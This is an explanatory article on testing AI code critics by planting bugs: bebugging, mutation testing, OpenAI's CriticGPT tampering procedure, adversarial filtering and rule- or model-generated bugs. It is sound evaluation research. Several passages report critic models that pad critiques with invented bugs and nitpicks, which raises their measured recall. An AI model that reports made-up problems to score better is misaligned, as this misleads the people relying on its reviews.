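# Planting Bugs and Errors to Measure How Well Critics Find Them

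## Why errors are planted and what they measure

One way to test reviewers is to plant a mistake in a piece of work, keep a record of it, and check whether the review mentions it. Software engineers have tried this on programmers and test suites since the 1970s. AI researchers now do it to language models, because the models have taken on a lot of reviewing. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reported that by October 2025 OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company.

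A small Python function is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. It should return the mean of each window of consecutive values in a list, so the list 2, 4, 6, 8 with a window of 2 gives 3, 5 and 7.

```python
def moving_average(values, window):
    """Mean of every run of `window` consecutive values.
    Returns an empty list if window is 0."""
    means = []
    for start in range(len(values) - window):
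        run = values[start:start + window]
        means.append(sum(run) / window)
    return means
```

The original loop ran over `range(len(values) - window + 1)`. An evaluator deleted the `+ 1`, so the loop now stops one iteration early and the function returns 3 and 5 but not 7. The deletion is a *planted error* because the evaluator made it on purpose and knows where it is and what it does.

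Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, read the function without knowing about the deletion. Ana writes that the loop ends one step too soon, so the last mean is missing. In two separate comments, Ben writes that the function crashes with a division by zero when the window is 0, and that the slice can run past the end of the list and raise an error.

Ana and Ben are *critics*. A critic is a person or model that reviews a piece of work and describes its errors, and the text it writes is a *critique*. Ana's critique reports the planted error and Ben's does not, but Ben has still found something. The function's description promises an empty list for a window of 0, and the original programmer forgot to handle that case. This is a *natural error*, one that a person or model made while trying to do the task correctly. Ben's comment about the slice is a *false alarm*, a reported problem that does not exist,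 since Python simply cuts a slice short at the end of a list. (The term also covers a correct piece of work that a critic judges faulty.)

*Recall* is the share of the known errors that a critic reports. *Precision* is the share of the critic's reported problems that are real. If the planted error is the only known error, Ana's recall is one out of one and Ben's is zero out of one. If the evaluator adds the division by zero to the list of known errors, each has a recall of one out of two. Ana's precision is one out of one and Ben's is one out of two with either list.

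### The missing denominator

Recall is the fraction of the errors in a piece of work that a critic finds, so measuring it requires knowing the total number of errors. A careful reader can perhaps list every error in an eight-line function, but nobody can do that for a large program. A critic that reports eight real errors in a large program has a recall of 100% if the program has eight errors and 20% if it has forty, and reading the critique doesn't help to tell which.

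Having a reviewer list all the errors in the work first requires a reviewer who is better than its author. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes the case in which none exists: people already struggle to spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, and a model trained on their ratings may learn to produce work whose errors they systematically miss. If a weaker reviewer makes the list, an evaluator who scores against it will give a stronger critic no credit for finding errors the reviewer missed, and may count the critic's best findings as false alarms.

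*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of how incomplete such lists can be. The researchers ran a critic model on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic raised a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique in hand, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had flagged, but it suggests that adding a second annotator is a poor way to find errors the first one missed.

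Planting gets around this because making an error takes much less skill than finding one. The evaluator who deleted the `+ 1` did not have to audit the function. A programmer who would never have noticed the bug in someone else's code can still plant it and recognise a correct description of it. McAleese and colleagues add that, without a known bug to check against, raters may be unable to verify an obscure claim and may not notice that a critique has left out something important. Their raters agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug. They also note that many unaltered answers contain no severe error, so an evaluator can collect many critiques of them and learn little.

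Planting errors gives an evaluator a quite narrow measurement, the critic's recall on those errors. If she plants 200 errors and the critic reports 130 of them, its recall is 65%, provided that she has judged correctly which critiques describe a planted error. To conclude that the critic also catches 65% of natural errors, she has to assume that it finds them as readily as planted ones. Whether that is true depends on how she made the planted errors.

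Precision also stays unknown. A comment that correctly describes a planted error is known to be right, but one that matches nothing on her list could be a false alarm or a natural error, and she can't tell which from the list. Neither of Ben's comments matched the planted error, and seeing that one was right and the other wrong took some knowledge of Python and a look at the function's description. Precision matters because a critic can raise its recall by making more claims. McAleese and colleagues found that the chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims in a critique, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more of the real ones.

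### From radar screens to language models

The practice came into programming from air defence. Radar operators in the American SAGE system might watch a screen for eight hours waiting for something very rare, such as an unidentified aircraft. The system fed them artificial events, which kept them alert and continuously measured each operator's performance. At the start of the 1970s, Gerald Weinberg proposed the same treatment for programmers in his book *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, calling it "bebugging". A system would insert random errors into a program, record where they were and hide the record from the programmer. Weinberg conceded that nobody could fake a bug as convincingly as an aircraft on a radar screen, and making planted bugs realistic is still the main difficulty with the method.

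In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting errors to estimate how many errors remained in a program. If testers have found most of the planted errors, they have probably found most of the natural ones too. Engineers called this fault seeding. It measures the program, whereas Weinberg's method measures the person looking for errors. Evaluators who test critics are using Weinberg's method, but when they treat the score as a forecast for real work, they also adopt Mills's assumption that the planted errors statistically resemble the natural ones.

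Mutation testing applied the idea to test suites. Its users make many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each changed by a fixed rule, and count how many make the tests fail. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) argued that such trivial errors could be worth catching because tests that uncover simple errors are, in many cases, also effective at uncovering much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect. If it held for critics, evaluators would have less reason to worry about how artificial their planted errors look. But the claim concerns tests, which run the program and compare outputs, and either a small error or a large one can make an output wrong. A critic mostly reads the code, so a model that notices a missing `+ 1` may not notice that the programmer misunderstood what the customer wanted.

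The first OpenAI work on critics used errors that people had planted in summaries of text. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story, and tested whether the critiques helped people find flaws. For each question, they used one summary by a model and two by the same paid labeler, an honest one and one that was wrong on purpose. The instructions asked for misleading summaries that were clearly wrong but would take a reader a long time to see through. Such a summary might contradict a hard-to-find part of the passage or leave out an important detail that is easy to overlook. The labeler also wrote one or more "intended" critiques describing the flaw, usually just one.

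Other labelers then wrote as many critiques of each summary as they could, either alone or with eight model-written critiques to draw on. On the model's own summaries, unassisted labelers found something to criticise 54% of the time and assisted labelers 78%. But Saunders and colleagues noted that the assisted labelers might have been accepting bad critiques because a model had offered them. Counting critiques can't rule this out, since a misleading critique of a good summary looks much like a good critique of a poor one.

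The misleading summaries were included to settle the question. The labelers who wrote them checked whether other labelers had reported the intended flaw. Labelers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without, each with a standard error of about five points. The writers also judged whether each critique was valid, and the valid share was about the same with help (71%) as without (73%), so the extra critiques were mostly real. Labelers also found about 0.2 valid flaws per summary that the writer had not intended, so a summary written around one planted error could also contain unplanned ones.

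Unassisted labelers found the intended flaw only 27% of the time, even though Saunders and colleagues set no time limit and told them to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time. The task was not especially hard, taking people up to about ten minutes. The result shows that reviewers who are told to be thorough can still miss a great deal, and without the planted flaws nobody could have measured how much. It does not estimate the share of ordinary flaws that people catch, because the researchers chose flaws that were hard to see.

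This experiment used planted errors to measure how well people found flaws in summaries, with and without a model's help, but people can easily disagree about what counts as a flaw in a summary. Saunders and colleagues suggested harder tasks with more objective answers, including coding, as one of the next steps. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI took up coding in 2024. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, a process they called "tampering", and scored the critic models themselves on whether they caught the bugs.

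### Using errors that somebody has already found

The main alternative to planting errors is to collect natural ones that have already been found. Software projects keep good records of these. A programmer proposes a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues review and approve before merging it into the shared code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used these records to build 1,000 open-source review tasks. Some of the bugs came from review comments that the programmer had acted on before the merge. For the rest, which reviewers had missed, the researchers started from the later repair and traced the faulty lines back to the pull request that had introduced them. An AI agent then reviewed the original change without any hint that it contained a bug. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, included the known bug in its five top-ranked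 comments in 79.6% of the cases that reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of the cases found afterwards.

These are real errors, so there is no question of whether they resemble natural ones, but the score still depends a good deal on who found them. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses only defects that survived into the merged code, and the best systems it tested found about a third. GPT-5 mini found 33.7% of them. In a study by Yang and colleagues, the same model found 33.4% of after-merge bugs but 54.7% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge. The near match between the two lower figures is partly luck, since the studies ran the model in different ways. The gap between 33.4% and 54.7% comes from one study with one set-up, and it suggests that models also find the bugs that people catch early easier. McAleese and colleagues saw something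 similar when they tested their critics on bugs that annotators had flagged during their ordinary work. Those bugs were more natural than the inserted ones but typically easier for people to spot, because a person had already spotted them.

Such a collection leaves out the errors that everybody missed. Because of how Yang and colleagues built theirs, human reviewers caught half of the bugs in it, but that is half of the bugs that somebody eventually found. Including the ones still in the code would lower the share by an unknown amount. A collection also can't establish a critic's precision if some real defects are unlabeled. Pereira and colleagues label one defect per pull request and note that there may be others. Gemini Code Assist, the commercial reviewer they tested, found only 8.1% of the labeled defects, but the three models that graded its comments rated 78.0% of them useful on average.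 Some of those comments may describe real defects that nobody had labeled, which the detection score doesn't count.

Trębacz and colleagues ran into the same limit at OpenAI. They tested how much their reviewer lost when they cut its computing budget, using a test set of comments that an earlier version had made and people had confirmed. The reviewer still found a large share of the serious issues on a small budget. But when a larger budget led it to raise a new issue, they could not tell from the test set whether the issue was real and would have had to ask people again.

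## Paying people to insert errors

McAleese and colleagues could have trained and tested their critics on natural errors, because some of the answers people were rating to train ChatGPT contained bad code. But many of those answers contain no severe error, and without a known bug, raters have trouble checking obscure claims and noticing what a critique has missed. The researchers also point out that style affects which of two critiques a rater prefers, so a critic that writes well can look better than it is.

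A known bug gives the rater something definite to look for, however well or badly the critique is written. An existing collection of bugs would also have done this, but McAleese and colleagues wanted code that resembled what a language model writes, so they paid people to insert bugs into ChatGPT's answers.

### The tampering procedure

The contractors who inserted the errors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Each task started from a question and ChatGPT's answer to it. The researchers selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. Answers in the training data were short, averaging under 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 95% of them had 660 or fewer.

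In this invented example, a user has asked ChatGPT for a function that merges overlapping room bookings, and a contractor has altered its answer.

```python
def merge_bookings(bookings):
    """Merge overlapping (start, end) bookings into single blocks."""
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(bookings):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1] = (merged[-1][0], end)
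        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

ChatGPT's version ended the merged block at `max(merged[-1][1], end)`, the later of the two end times. The contractor replaced that with `end`. The function still works when each booking ends later than the one before it, which is probably the case a reader would try first. But if one booking runs from 9 to 17 and another from 10 to 11, the merged block runs from 9 to 11, and the room looks free from 11 to 17.

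Next, the contractor describes the bug as if she had caught it in code review. She might write that the merged block ends too early when one booking falls inside another, and that the code should keep the later end time. This account of the planted error is the *reference description*, which raters later use to score critiques. It is also a critique itself, since it is written as a review comment. McAleese and colleagues call it the "gold critique".

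She then has to use a critic model to check that the bug is hard enough to find. The model usually writes a different critique each time it runs, so one critique, or *sample*, might include the wrong end time while the next includes only the function's lack of input validation. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to verify that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three samples, but did not strictly enforce this.

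Finally, the contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one she wrote herself. She rates whether each one reports the planted bug (OpenAI calls this "critique-bug inclusion"), whether it misses other serious problems, whether it contains nitpicks or invented bugs, and how good it is overall. If she planted several bugs, she rates inclusion separately for each one.

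Having one person do all of this saves a lot of effort. OpenAI explained in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that the person who inserted a bug could easily tell when a critique had caught it. But she also has to judge her own work. Contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, and when OpenAI evaluated critiques written by people, it made sure that nobody rated their own. Even so, contractors occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or more comprehensive than the gold one. This makes sense because the gold critique covers only the inserted bugs, so a critique that also finds one of ChatGPT's own mistakes is a better review.

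Collecting the altered answers took several months. The researchers used most of them to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, and held some back for testing. To check that the edits left no obvious trace, they also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, which was difficult for small models.

### What the filter does to recall

Asking contractors to beat a critic is a form of *adversarial collection*, in which people or programs choose test items because a particular model fails on them. As McAleese and colleagues wanted, the bugs became noticeably subtler, and both the critics and the researchers found them harder to spot. The team updated the contractors' critic twice, so much of the training data was adversarial to ChatGPT and much of it to an early version of CriticGPT. If they had kept the first critic, contractors could have continued to satisfy the rule with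 bugs that a newer critic would catch easily.

Collecting bugs this way causes a problem when the set is used to measure recall. Suppose contractors write 2,000 bugs. The critic catches half of them with probability 0.9 per sample and the other half with probability 0.3, so its mean recall is 0.60. Under a strict one-in-three rule, a bug stays in the set unless the critic catches it in all three samples. If the critic catches a bug with probability *p* in each sample, and the samples are independent, the bug stays with probability 1 − *p*³, which is 0.271 for an easy bug and 0.973 for a hard one.

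| | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs written | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that the critic catches one, per sample | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Bugs that survive the filter | 271 | 973 | 1,244 |
| Survivors that the critic catches in a new sample | 244 | 292 | 536 |

The critic catches 536 of the 1,244 survivors, a recall of 0.43. Recall is lower than before because the filter removed nearly three-quarters of the easy bugs and almost none of the hard ones, not because the critic got worse or any bug became harder to find. Recall on the filtered set therefore depends on the filtering rule, and does not measure how often the critic catches bugs in general, or even bugs that contractors write. If the contractors kept only bugs that the critic missed in all three samples, a single easy bug would survive on average, and recall would fall to 0.30.

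An evaluator who saves money by reusing the three filtering samples to score the critic will get an even lower number, 0.36 in this example. Some bugs survived the filter only because the critic was unlucky, and reusing the samples counts that bad luck against it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard academic questions, is a real example of luck in filtering. The collectors tried to exclude questions that existing models could answer, so the models' low scores are partly by design. The models still got some of the remaining questions right when tested again, because their answers vary from run to run.

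The filter is also unfair to the critic that the contractors used. A second critic with the same overall recall of 0.60 would still score 0.60 on the surviving bugs if its successes were independent of the first critic's, and it would appear to beat the first critic by 17 points. If the two critics found exactly the same bugs easy, both would score 0.43. Real pairs of critics presumably fall in between.

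Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the size of this unfairness in ordinary language tests. They took four question sets, used each of 18 models in turn to filter out the easy questions, and tested all 18 on the rest. Stronger filters generally lowered every model's score. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered the questions. But all but the weakest models, which had no room to fall, also dropped several places in the ranking when the filter used the same underlying model, and none rose.

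Those experiments filtered existing questions. Phang and colleagues also looked at questions that people had written to fool a given model, which is closer to tampering, and found signs of the same thing. In two rounds of one such set, most models did no better than chance, and the targeted model did markedly worse than chance. The researchers were cautious about drawing conclusions from so few sets of this kind. They advised testing a wide range of models and not measuring a set's difficulty with the model that helped to build it.

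They also found that questions human annotators had disagreed about made up a larger share of the filtered sets. The same should happen with planted bugs when a contractor makes a harmless edit that she believes is a bug. A good critic will not report it, so it passes the filter every time. Adding 100 such edits to the 2,000 bugs in the example would make them just under 5% of what the contractors wrote and over 7% of what passed the filter. Filtering for difficulty therefore makes it more important to check that each bug is real.

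A set filtered to be hard for one model is also not necessarily hard for others. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took multiple-choice questions from a bank used to test Ukrainian judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. When shown only the options for the remaining questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. This task is very different from code review, but an evaluator who collected bugs that last year's critic missed could easily see a similar jump with this year's critic. Only part of that jump would be progress, because the filter targeted only the older model.

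Benchmark builders still filter this way. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks on which leading models scored consistently high, then used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to find the hardest groups of tasks and kept only those. Leaving room for improvement is reasonable, because a test that every critic passes can't show which critic is better. But the resulting scores are useful mainly for comparing critics that weren't used for filtering.

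### Contractors against models

McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors altered answers as a code-review job, and compared their critiques with those of CriticGPT and of ChatGPT prompted to criticise the code. Both models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught more than ChatGPT. Raters who did not know where a critique came from preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time.

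The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, whereas the models worked only from the question and the answer. The contractors could also decline tasks, but they turned down only 4%, typically because the text was not in English or the task was broken.

After reading the human critiques, McAleese and colleagues attributed most of the gap to three causes, which they list from most to least important. The contractors made fewer comments when they worked without a model's help. They sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. And some of the planted bugs were hard to spot.

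The first of these complicates the result. Longer critiques tend to catch more bugs, so part of the models' lead may come from how much they were willing to report. A contractor who noticed something odd about the end time in `merge_bookings` but decided not to mention it gets the same score as one who noticed nothing. On a separate set of bugs, the models' longer critiques also contained many more nitpicks and invented problems than the contractors' did. Instructions that got the contractors to write more might have narrowed the gap in recall, but perhaps also led them to report more nitpicks and invented problems.

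The filter probably doesn't explain the models' lead. Contractors had been looking for bugs that ChatGPT or an early CriticGPT would sometimes miss, and nobody had screened the bugs against human reviewers, so if anything the filter should have held the models back. A different bias could have favored the models, because the inserters and the reviewers came from the same pool. Someone trying to write a subtle bug may well choose one that she would have overlooked herself, and her colleagues are likely to overlook similar bugs.

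ChatGPT's lead over the contractors is better evidence than CriticGPT's lead, because CriticGPT had trained on thousands of critiques of bugs that the same pool of people had planted under the same instructions. That training partly prepared it for the test. It also makes the gap between the two models harder to interpret, as does the possibility that contractors checked test bugs against a model. Any they checked against ChatGPT would put ChatGPT at a disadvantage, and any they checked against an early CriticGPT would probably put its successor at a disadvantage.

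The result compares models with the contractors in the study, not with programmers in general. McAleese and colleagues thought it was surely possible to find people who would outperform the models of the day. They claimed only that the contractors were representative of the experienced people OpenAI was paying to check ChatGPT's code. OpenAI needed this comparison because it wanted to know whether a critic could help those people.

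All of this dates from June 2024, when the critics were GPT-4 models reading short answers. OpenAI noted that the work focused on errors a reviewer can point to in one place, while real mistakes are sometimes spread over many parts of an answer. Models have improved a great deal since then, and they are given more to look at. Trębacz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment in practice. When they gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole code base and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. The 2024 experiment showed that a model could already beat paid reviewers at finding planted bugs in a page of Python, but it didn't show how large the gap would be today, or how people and models would compare on a large project that the people knew well.

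### Instructing the inserters

An inserter told only to "make it subtle" will probably repeat a few tricks that work. Saunders and colleagues asked the people who wrote their misleading summaries to vary the kind of flaw, and code needs the same variety. Changing an operator or a boundary is easy, but removing the handling of an unusual input or misreading the user's request takes more thought. The mix of errors also affects what a critic learns when it is trained on them. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A sensible precaution is to collect a few dozen natural errors first, sort them by type, and give inserters a quota for each type.

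The instructions should also distinguish how hard a bug is to find from how debatable it is. The flaws in the misleading summaries had to be hard to spot but clearly wrong, and Saunders and colleagues also asked for severe ones. The booking bug meets that standard, because anyone who sees 9 to 17 turn into 9 to 11 will agree that the function is broken. Raters will argue about whether a critic should have mentioned a slightly inefficient loop, so a bug like that does not qualify.

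For most bugs, the inserter can show that the change is a bug by supplying an input on which the original code gives the right result and the altered code gives a wrong one. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) applies a stricter rule to a set of buggy programs, some of which people helped write or edit. A program counts as a bug only if it runs and fails at least one unit test, a small automatic check of the program's behaviour. Evaluators should allow some exceptions, because a function with a security hole may pass every ordinary test, and a critic ought to find such bugs.

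The inserter should write the reference description right after making the edit, while she still remembers what she changed. It should state where the bug is, which input triggers it, what wrong result it produces and how to fix it. Saunders and colleagues told their critique writers not to combine unrelated issues and to avoid broad complaints such as "This answer could be better". Both rules suit reference descriptions too. If a description covers two bugs, a rater won't know whether to count a critique that mentions only one of them. If the inserter writes only that the merging logic is wrong, almost any comment about merging will seem to match.

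It helps to give inserters code they understand. The reviewers in the 2024 experiment sometimes did not know the relevant library. An inserter who doesn't know it will tend to plant generic Python mistakes or break something without realising how, and should be free to decline the task. How inserters are paid also matters, because a fee per bug would reward them for writing bugs quickly. Saunders and colleagues paid their labelers by the hour.

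If inserters work against a critic, the evaluator should record which version they used, how many samples they drew and how many times they tried. The number of tries matters because an inserter can run the check again. An easy bug from the worked example has a 27% chance of passing on one try and a 47% chance of passing at least once in two. The evaluator should also save each inserter's first attempt, made before the inserter sees any of the critic's output, and test critics on a random sample of those. With 200 of the 2,000 bugs from the example, the evaluator would estimate the critic's recall on unfiltered bugs at about 60%, give or take seven points. The evaluator could then use the filtered bugs for training or for comparing other critics, and still have a recall figure that does not depend on the filter.

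Somebody also has to check the inserters' work. When contractors compared critiques for McAleese and colleagues, they had to explain their ratings, and a second, more experienced person reviewed a random sample of their tasks (14% for the median contractor). The researchers also answered questions about the guidance and individual tasks in a Slack channel. Inserters need a similar way to ask questions, because written instructions will not settle every case. Someone will ask, for instance, whether deleting a comment that warns about a danger counts as planting a bug, and every inserter should get the same answer.

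## Generating errors with rules and language models

McAleese and colleagues needed several months to collect altered answers from contractors. Software can plant errors much faster and for very little money. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) spent roughly $1,000 generating about 50,000 bugs in 128 Python projects. But a contractor decides what kind of mistake to make, where to put it and how well to hide it. With software, the evaluator has to make these choices in advance through the rules, the prompt or the training data, and some methods allow much less control than others.

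Most of these methods come from research on program repair, in which a model has to fix a buggy program. An evaluator can show the same programs to a critic, but the published difficulty figures measure how hard the bugs are to fix. A repair model is told that the program has a bug, but a critic usually isn't.

Here is an invented function from a library's lending system that each method could alter.

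```python
def overdue_fees(loans, today, daily_fee=0.25, grace_days=3):
    """Fee owed by each member. A loan is free until it is more than
    `grace_days` late. After that, every late day counts."""
    fees = {}
    for loan in loans:
        late = (today - loan.due).days
        if late > grace_days:
            fees[loan.member] = fees.get(loan.member, 0) + late * daily_fee
    return fees
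```

### Mutation rules

A mutation tool finds places in a program where one of its rules applies, makes the change and saves the changed program as a mutant. A rule that shifts comparisons would turn `late > grace_days` into `late >= grace_days`. A member exactly three days late would then owe 75 cents instead of nothing.

Two widely used tools are PIT for Java and mutmut for Python. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), a framework that turns coding exercises into debugging tasks, lists their default rules. The main rules are shown here in Python, though some belong to only one of the tools.

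| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Shift a comparison | `i < n` becomes `i <= n` |
| Change a constant | `nums[0]` becomes `nums[1]` |
| Negate a condition | `x == y` becomes `x != y` |
| Reverse a membership test | `x in seen` becomes `x not in seen` |
| Swap a logical connector | `a and b` becomes `a or b` |
| Swap an arithmetic operator | `a + b` becomes `a - b` |
| Replace an argument | `f(x, k)` becomes `f(None, k)` |
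| Swap a string method | `s.find(c)` becomes `s.rfind(c)` |
| Change the control flow | `continue` becomes `break` |
| Remove a call | `nums.sort()` disappears |
| Make a shallower copy | `deepcopy(grid)` becomes `copy(grid)` |
| Replace a return value | `return total` becomes `return None` |

Most of these produce a faulty condition or faulty arithmetic. The benchmark sorts defects into 23 kinds, and matching each rule to the nearest kind covers only 10 of them. The other 13 include changing a list while looping over it, leaving out an input check, calling a function that a newer version of a library has removed, and blocking a program that is supposed to do several things at once. The researchers who drew up the 23 kinds and did the matching were arguing for using language models instead, so the exact fraction doesn't mean much, but the gap is real. A rule matches a small pattern in the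 code regardless of what the code is for, so it can't imitate a programmer who misread the specification.

Evaluators can go beyond the defaults by writing their own rules. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, wrote 13 rules to test code reviewers. Some removed the code that cleans up user input, put a password directly in the program, or dropped the `await` that makes a program wait for a result. They applied the rules to eight code templates in TypeScript, Python and Go, producing 100 test cases already annotated for scoring. Each rule needs code that contains what it changes, such as a function with an `await` to remove, and templates guarantee that it is there. But using templates limits variety, because a hundred cases from eight templates share a lot of code. The changes to review were also small, with a median of five lines.

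Once someone has written the rules, running them takes almost no effort. The evaluator has full control over the type of error and an exact record of where it is, but very little control over difficulty, and rule-made bugs tend to be easy. In an early pilot for *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, frontier models scored at least 90% on such bugs, both at passing the tests and at changing only the lines that needed it. Scores that high left little room for comparing models, which is what the researchers wanted to do.

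Rules fail in two main ways. Some mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, in a loop that finds the largest number in a list, replacing `>` with `>=` doesn't change the result. Other mutants are so odd that a critic can spot them without understanding the program. If a rule turned `late * daily_fee` into `late - daily_fee`, the function would subtract money from a number of days.

### Prompting a model

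The simplest way to generate bugs with a language model is to show it a function and ask for one. For SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues told OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite a function with a logical bug that would break existing tests. Each prompt included three suggestions drawn at random from a list of nine, such as mishandling an empty list or silently ignoring an error. They also asked for a subtle bug and forbade comments pointing it out, because the model otherwise tended to label its own bugs.

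They also tried two indirect ways of getting bugs. In one, they deleted a function's body, asked the model to rewrite it from the header and description without mentioning bugs, and kept the versions that broke a test. In the other, they gave the model an old pull request and had it undo those changes in the current code. The table compares these methods with SWE-smith's own mutation rules. The cost per bug is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that broke at least one test.

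| Method | Cost per attempt | Attempts that broke a test | Cost per bug | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation rules | 0.00¢ | 40.2% | 0.0¢ | 5 |
| Ask for a bug | 0.38¢ | 56.0% | 0.7¢ | 3 |
| Ask for a rewrite | 3.93¢ | 35.0% | 11.2¢ | 24 |
| Ask to undo an old change | 5.53¢ | 33.8% | 16.4¢ | 14 |

Even the most expensive bug costs far less than a contractor's time. The rewrites also make it harder to test critics, because a model that writes a function from scratch changes many lines, most of which may be fine. The evaluator knows from the failed test that something is wrong, but she has to find the error before she can score a critique.

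An attempt can also fail because no test runs the altered code. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) first maps which functions the tests run and plants bugs only there. In 25 projects, this raised the share of successful attempts from 35.0% to 50.7%. But the resulting set has no bugs in untested code, where a good critic would be most useful.

Random suggestions only nudge the model towards a type of bug. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* gives the evaluator more control by making most of the choices before the model sees the program:

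1. A filter sets aside the lines that cannot safely change, such as function headers.
2. The software picks at random an operation (insert, delete or replace a line), one of five defect categories, and a set of lines that the model may alter.
3. A language model receives the task description, the correct solution and these choices. It alters one line and names the kind of bug it has planted.
4. The software runs the unit tests and keeps the program only if it fails.

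The researchers repeated this 20 times for each program, using GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert the defects. They took the categories from Orthogonal Defect Classification, a 1992 scheme for sorting software defects, and kept the five that a change to the code can produce.

| Category | Example of a defect |
|---|---|
| Assignment | Several calls share one list by accident |
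| Checking | A condition is off by one, or a check is missing |
| Algorithm | A formula is wrong, or a loop never ends |
| Build/Package/Merge | The code relies on a function that the library no longer has |
| Timing/Serialization | A slow call holds up everything else |

Picking the category at random spreads the bugs across all five categories. Otherwise, a model tends to keep producing one kind, typically Checking, where the mutation rules are also concentrated.

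Suppose the software picks "replace", "Algorithm" and the line that adds up the fees in `overdue_fees`. The model might change `late * daily_fee` to `(late - grace_days) * daily_fee`. A member who is five days late would then pay for two days instead of five. Many libraries might charge that way, and only the function's description shows that this one charges for every late day. The model can plant such a mistake because it has the description as well as the code.

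Next, the software combines up to four of these bugs in one program, at least three lines apart. The bugs should be independent, meaning that fixing one doesn't change the edits needed to fix another. A second version of the pipeline plants bugs in blocks of up to four neighbouring lines, or up to 30 in files from real projects. It keeps a block only if a test still fails when the block is partly restored, although for the 30-line blocks it checks this only by restoring one line at a time.

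Planted bugs can interact even when they are a few lines apart. In about 1.65% of the inspected repairs that passed the tests, one planted bug had changed the effect of another. That is rare enough for most purposes, but an evaluator testing critics would have to decide whether a single comment on two interacting bugs counts as one find or two.

The pipeline controls the type of error well but the difficulty only loosely. The prompt specifies a "HARD" bug, but how hard the bug is depends on the model that inserts it. The repair models fixed 83.1% of the bugs that GPT-5.1-Codex had planted, 75.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 67.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. An evaluator who changes the inserting model between rounds of testing could easily mistake a change in bug difficulty for a change in the critics' performance.

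The researchers also made the set harder by removing the 1,838 programs, out of 7,589, that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 85.7% of the bugs in the full set and 81.4% in the filtered one.

On the full set, the best pass rate was 84.7% and the best score for changing only the necessary lines was 78.1%. In the pilot, which used rule-style bugs, both were at least 90%. Model-written bugs seem harder, but the comparison is rough, and part of the difference arises because many programs in the full set contain several bugs at once.

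### Training a model to write the edit

Language models prompted to plant bugs can do this badly. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) examined DebugBench, an earlier set of bugs that GPT-4 had planted, and found that 832 of its 1,414 buggy Python programs were not valid Python. Others revealed the bug through a comment such as "Here is the bug" or a variable whose value mentioned it. When the researchers prompted models themselves, mostly small open ones, the bugs were often too simple.

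They then trained models on pairs of correct and buggy programs to read the correct version and write out the buggy one. In many cases the models returned the program unchanged, since copying a whole program is easy. They finally succeeded by training a model to write only a *diff*, the format programmers use to show an edit, which marks each deleted line with a minus and each added line with a plus. To write a diff, the model has to specify what changes.

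The training pairs came from Project CodeNet, a collection of almost 14 million submissions to 4,053 programming problems. The researchers paired a user's accepted solution with the same user's rejected one if the two were at least 70% similar. The errors were therefore natural ones. After putting all the programs into a standard layout, the researchers kept a pair only if its diff met four conditions:

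- It both deleted and added something.
- Its deleted and added text came to no more than a quarter of the combined length of the two programs.
- It did not touch any `import` statement.
- Its deleted and added text were more than 60% but less than 80% similar, after sorting the characters of each.

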